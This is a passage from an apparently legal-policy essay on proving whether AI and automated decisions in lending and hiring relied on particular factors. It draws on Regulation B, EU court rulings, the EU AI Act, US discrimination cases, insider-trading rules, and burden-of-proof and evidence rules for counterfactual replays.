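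It is less certain when anyone will enforce them. xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) lists its claims, which concern free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The US Department of Justice later joined the case with an equal protection claim. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), published on 27 November, explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the new Act. The attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court decides that motion. The Act gives individual applicants no new right to sue.

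### The factors a lender actually used

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must state the specific "principal reason(s)" or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't comply by choosing a plausible reason from the file after the decision.

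"Considered" and "scored" require different evidence. When a person decides, the commentary requires the stated reasons to come from factors that person actually reviewed, which is closer to access than to causal reliance. When a scoring system decides, the reasons must come from factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. A language model that reads a whole file fits neither description well. Rerunning the model with changed inputs can at least show that a stated reason is doubtful, for instance if the explanation cites income but changing the income barely affects the refusal rate.

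The commentary accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. In the earlier example of a points system, the pass mark is 600 and the applicant scores 597 because a note about medical leave costs her 5 points. Suppose she is 50 points below that average on payment history and 30 below on income, but well above it on everything else. This method ranks the note last of the three. Yet removing the note would have got her the loan, as would an average score on either of the others. All three factors were pivotal, so the but-for test can't determine which were the principal reasons. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so if she had four larger shortfalls, the note might not appear in the letter.

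The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally forbids creditors to obtain or use medical information when deciding whether someone is eligible for credit. Under the implementing regulation, a creditor that receives such information without asking for it has not obtained it unlawfully, but may use it only under an exception. A note left over from old correspondence would probably count as unsolicited. If so, its presence in the file would be lawful, and the legal dispute would be about its use. The 22-point effect in the worked replay would be strong evidence of use, whatever the lender's letter said.

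The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the rule on reasons to AI in two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give specific reasons, and that ticking the nearest box on a sample form isn't enough if the box doesn't reflect the actual reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so an auditor should check a circular's current status before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute, the regulation and the official commentary, so it applies whatever the status of the circulars.

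### When another company produces the score

EU law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court rejected the argument that the agency only calculates a score and the bank makes the decision.

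The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank to explain the score, but the bank did not understand it, and the agency that did would not owe her an explanation.

The judgment doesn't define how strongly the bank must draw on the score. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the EU Court relied on that finding. The finding is only evidence that the bank's decisions agree with the score, since the bank may see the same missed payments as the agency. A threshold comparison, or decisions made with the score hidden, would be better evidence of causal reliance. An agency could offer the same kind of evidence to show that banks do not draw strongly on its scores.

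A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough, but a complex formula would not. A replay can establish the effect of such a change, though a company that chooses which change to describe could still leave out an important item.

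The EU's AI Act adds duties about human oversight and explanation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, so an auditor would test the reviewer conditions from the previous section. Article 86 applies when someone has made a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. The person affected can demand an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining that role accurately requires evidence of reliance, which a list of the reviewer's powers would not provide.

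Article 14 does not yet apply. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for listed uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The amendment seems not to have changed the August 2026 date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the amendment postponed that classification, so applicants may not be able to use the right effectively before December 2027.

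In the United States, rules on human review consider both what the reviewer is able to do and what she does. California's privacy regulations, whose requirements for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) explains that a lender can avoid this description if a person knows how to interpret the output, has authority to change the decision, and reviews and analyses the output along with other relevant information. The first two conditions are capacities, and the third is something the person must do. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review similarly requires a trained reviewer who has authority and "does not default to the system output". An auditor can use planted errors, but not a training certificate, to test whether the reviewer meets that last requirement.

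### But-for causes and motivating factors

US discrimination law uses at least two tests of causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the but-for test as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". This is very close to replaying a decision with one input changed. The Court also accepted that an event can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by pointing to another factor that was also necessary. The but-for test applies to claims of age discrimination in employment and to claims of racial discrimination in contracts under an 1866 statute.

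Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment, also allows a weaker test. A worker can win by proving that one of these was "a motivating factor", even if other factors motivated the decision too. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision without that factor, the court can declare the practice unlawful and award legal fees, but can't award damages or order the employer to hire the worker.

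Who bears the burden of proof can decide such a case. Suppose a hiring screener rejects a candidate 74% of the time under her own name and 52% of the time under a name associated with another race, as in the worked replay. The probability that the name was pivotal is again between 30% and 65%. Under a but-for test, the candidate has to show that this probability is more than 50%. She can't do so from these replays, so her claim fails. Under the motivating-factor test, the employer has to show that it would probably have rejected her anyway in order to limit what she can recover. The probability of that is between 35% and 70%, so the employer can't show it from the same replays either.

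That comparison holds only if a causal effect of 22 points amounts to a motive, which is debatable. These disparate treatment claims require intent, and a language model's response to a name isn't obviously the employer's intent. The evidence of intent is more straightforward if the employer had seen an audit with this result and kept using the screener.

The but-for and NESS tests also give different results when a decision is overdetermined. If a candidate's name and a missing qualification would each have led to rejection on its own, the name fails the but-for test as *Bostock* states it but counts as a cause under the NESS test. Under Title VII, the candidate might still prove that the name was a motivating factor, but the employer would have a good defence against damages.

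Courts have also had to decide whether a judge relied on an algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a trial judge told Eric Loomis that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge later explained that the scores only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores, provided the scores are not the determining factor and the judge gives independent reasons for the sentence.

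The judge made this statement only after the decision. It may well have been true, but the evidence would have been better if the judge had recorded a view on the sentence before the score was available.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that he had not proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the trial judge actually relied on gender. This holding treats gender as a factor only if the judge used it directly. If gender changes the score and the score changes the sentence, gender has a total effect on the sentence even if the judge never thinks about it. To measure that effect, Loomis would have needed to rerun COMPAS with his gender changed, but the company treated its method as a trade secret.

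When a vendor's software screens job applicants, the parties may also disagree about who made the decision. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used it and got none of them. Workday argued that it only supplies a tool and that its customers make the hiring decisions. An employer that never saw Mobley's application could reply that Workday's software had rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. One of her reasons was that Mobley received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which made it plausible that the decision was automated. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. The rulings allow Mobley to try to prove his claims, but neither found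 that the software rejected anyone because of age.

An auditor of such a case needs evidence about both companies. Rerunning applications on the vendor's system can show whether an applicant's age changes the recommendation, and the employer's logs can show whether anyone opened the applications that the software ranked low. If nobody did, the employer relied on the ranking when it didn't interview those applicants, regardless of the contract between the companies. Colorado's new Act requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases according to their "relative fault". It also voids contract terms under which one company would pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception for developers whose customers used a tool in an unintended way. Relative fault can differ from relative influence, since an employer that switched off a vendor's safeguards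 could bear most of the fault even if the vendor's score was the main cause of the rejections.

### Awareness in place of use

US insider trading law had the same problem of proof and largely stopped requiring evidence that a trader used inside information. Suppose an executive sells shares knowing that her company is about to report a loss. She may have sold because of the news, or because a tax bill was due. In the 1990s, federal courts disagreed about whether prosecutors and regulators had to prove that a trader used the information or only that the trader had it.

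In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), an appeals court favoured a possession standard, remarking that information "can not lay idle in the human brain". In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), another court required use but allowed a strong inference of use from possession. The trader could rebut that inference by showing that the information did not cause the trade. In *United States v. Smith* (1998), a third court required proof of use in a criminal prosecution and refused to presume it.

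The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, settled most of the dispute over whether a trader must use inside information or only be aware of it. Under the rule, a person trades "on the basis of" inside information if she was "aware" of it when she made the trade. An auditor therefore has to prove that she had access to the information and knew it. An executive who knew the news can no longer defend herself by showing that she would have made the same sale anyway to pay a tax bill.

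A trader accused of insider trading can defend herself by showing that she committed to the trade before she learned the information, for example in a written plan that fixed the amount, price and date. An officer's judgement recorded before she sees a recommendation is the same kind of evidence. People can abuse this defence by committing to a trade when they already expect news, so amendments adopted in 2022 require company directors and officers to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and trading under it.

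A company has a further defence if the individual who decided on the trade was unaware of the information and the company had reasonable policies to prevent such trades. This is why information barriers matter legally. But the rule was written for people, and it is unclear what awareness would mean for a trading agent with a confidential document in its prompt. The prompt text would show presence and recorded access, but someone would still have to decide whose awareness counts.

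An awareness rule would be too strict for most automated decisions. A lender inevitably holds information that it is not allowed to use, such as an applicant's sex or an unsolicited medical note, and it may need some of this information to test whether its decisions are fair. Treating possession as use would encourage lenders to delete the evidence an auditor needs.

### Evidence that only the operator can produce

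In most lawsuits, the person who brings a claim has to prove it, usually by showing that it is more likely true than not. An applicant who claims that a screener held her medical note against her often can't do this alone, because the lender has the file and the prompt, and the model's provider controls the model. Legal systems deal with this by shifting the burden of proof and by giving the weaker side access to evidence.

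EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the respondent once a claimant establishes facts "from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in the 1989 *Danfoss* case, where workers at a Danish company could not tell how it calculated pay supplements. The Court held that if women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay practice was not discriminatory. The women did not have to identify which criterion caused the gap. A pattern in past decisions could therefore be enough, on its own, for an auditor to make the operator produce replays.

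Title VII has a narrower rule of this kind. A worker who claims that an employer's practices disadvantage a group must normally identify the particular practice responsible. But if the elements of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A single call to a language model that weighs forty fields at once may qualify. The employer could answer that replays can separate the fields, so it would have a reason to make replays possible.

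In US civil cases, a party can ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents and electronic data that the other side controls. A plaintiff might use this to request a replay, but the lender may not control a model it rents, and might not be able to obtain the version that made the decision. Trade secrets cause further disputes. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court considered TrueAllele, a program prosecutors had used to link a murder defendant to a mixed DNA sample. The developer estimated that reading its 170,000 lines of code would take eight and a half years. The court still ordered the prosecution to give the defence access to the code and development records under a protective order, so that its experts could test the program's reliability. For a language model, reading the code would help much less than running the model on edited files.

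Under the EU Court's judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the individual can see. An authority could in principle use the same procedure to supervise a replay without revealing the model to the applicant.

Record-keeping rules often don't require companies to keep everything needed for a replay. Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months. Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to show compliance, and gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples. Neither expressly requires the lender to keep the exact prompt, the sampling settings or a working copy of the model. If a US company loses electronic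 evidence that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, a federal court can presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of it. A provider that retires an old model in the ordinary course of business will rarely have that intent.

When only the lender can run a replay, its results also need independent checks. A lender could try several neutral notes in private and report the one with the smallest effect. The parties, or a court-appointed expert, should agree on the edits, the placebo edits and the number of runs before the lender starts. The expert should supervise the runs and receive every result. A positive control is also needed, because a lender has little reason to notice that its test couldn't have detected an effect.

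If the replay is no longer possible, the burden of proof may decide the case. Suppose the officer refused the loan after seeing the recommendation to refuse it, and the provider has since deleted the model. Under a rule like the one in Colorado's drafts, the law would presume that the recommendation influenced her unless the lender had other evidence that it didn't. If the applicant instead had to prove but-for causation, the missing evidence would probably defeat the claim.
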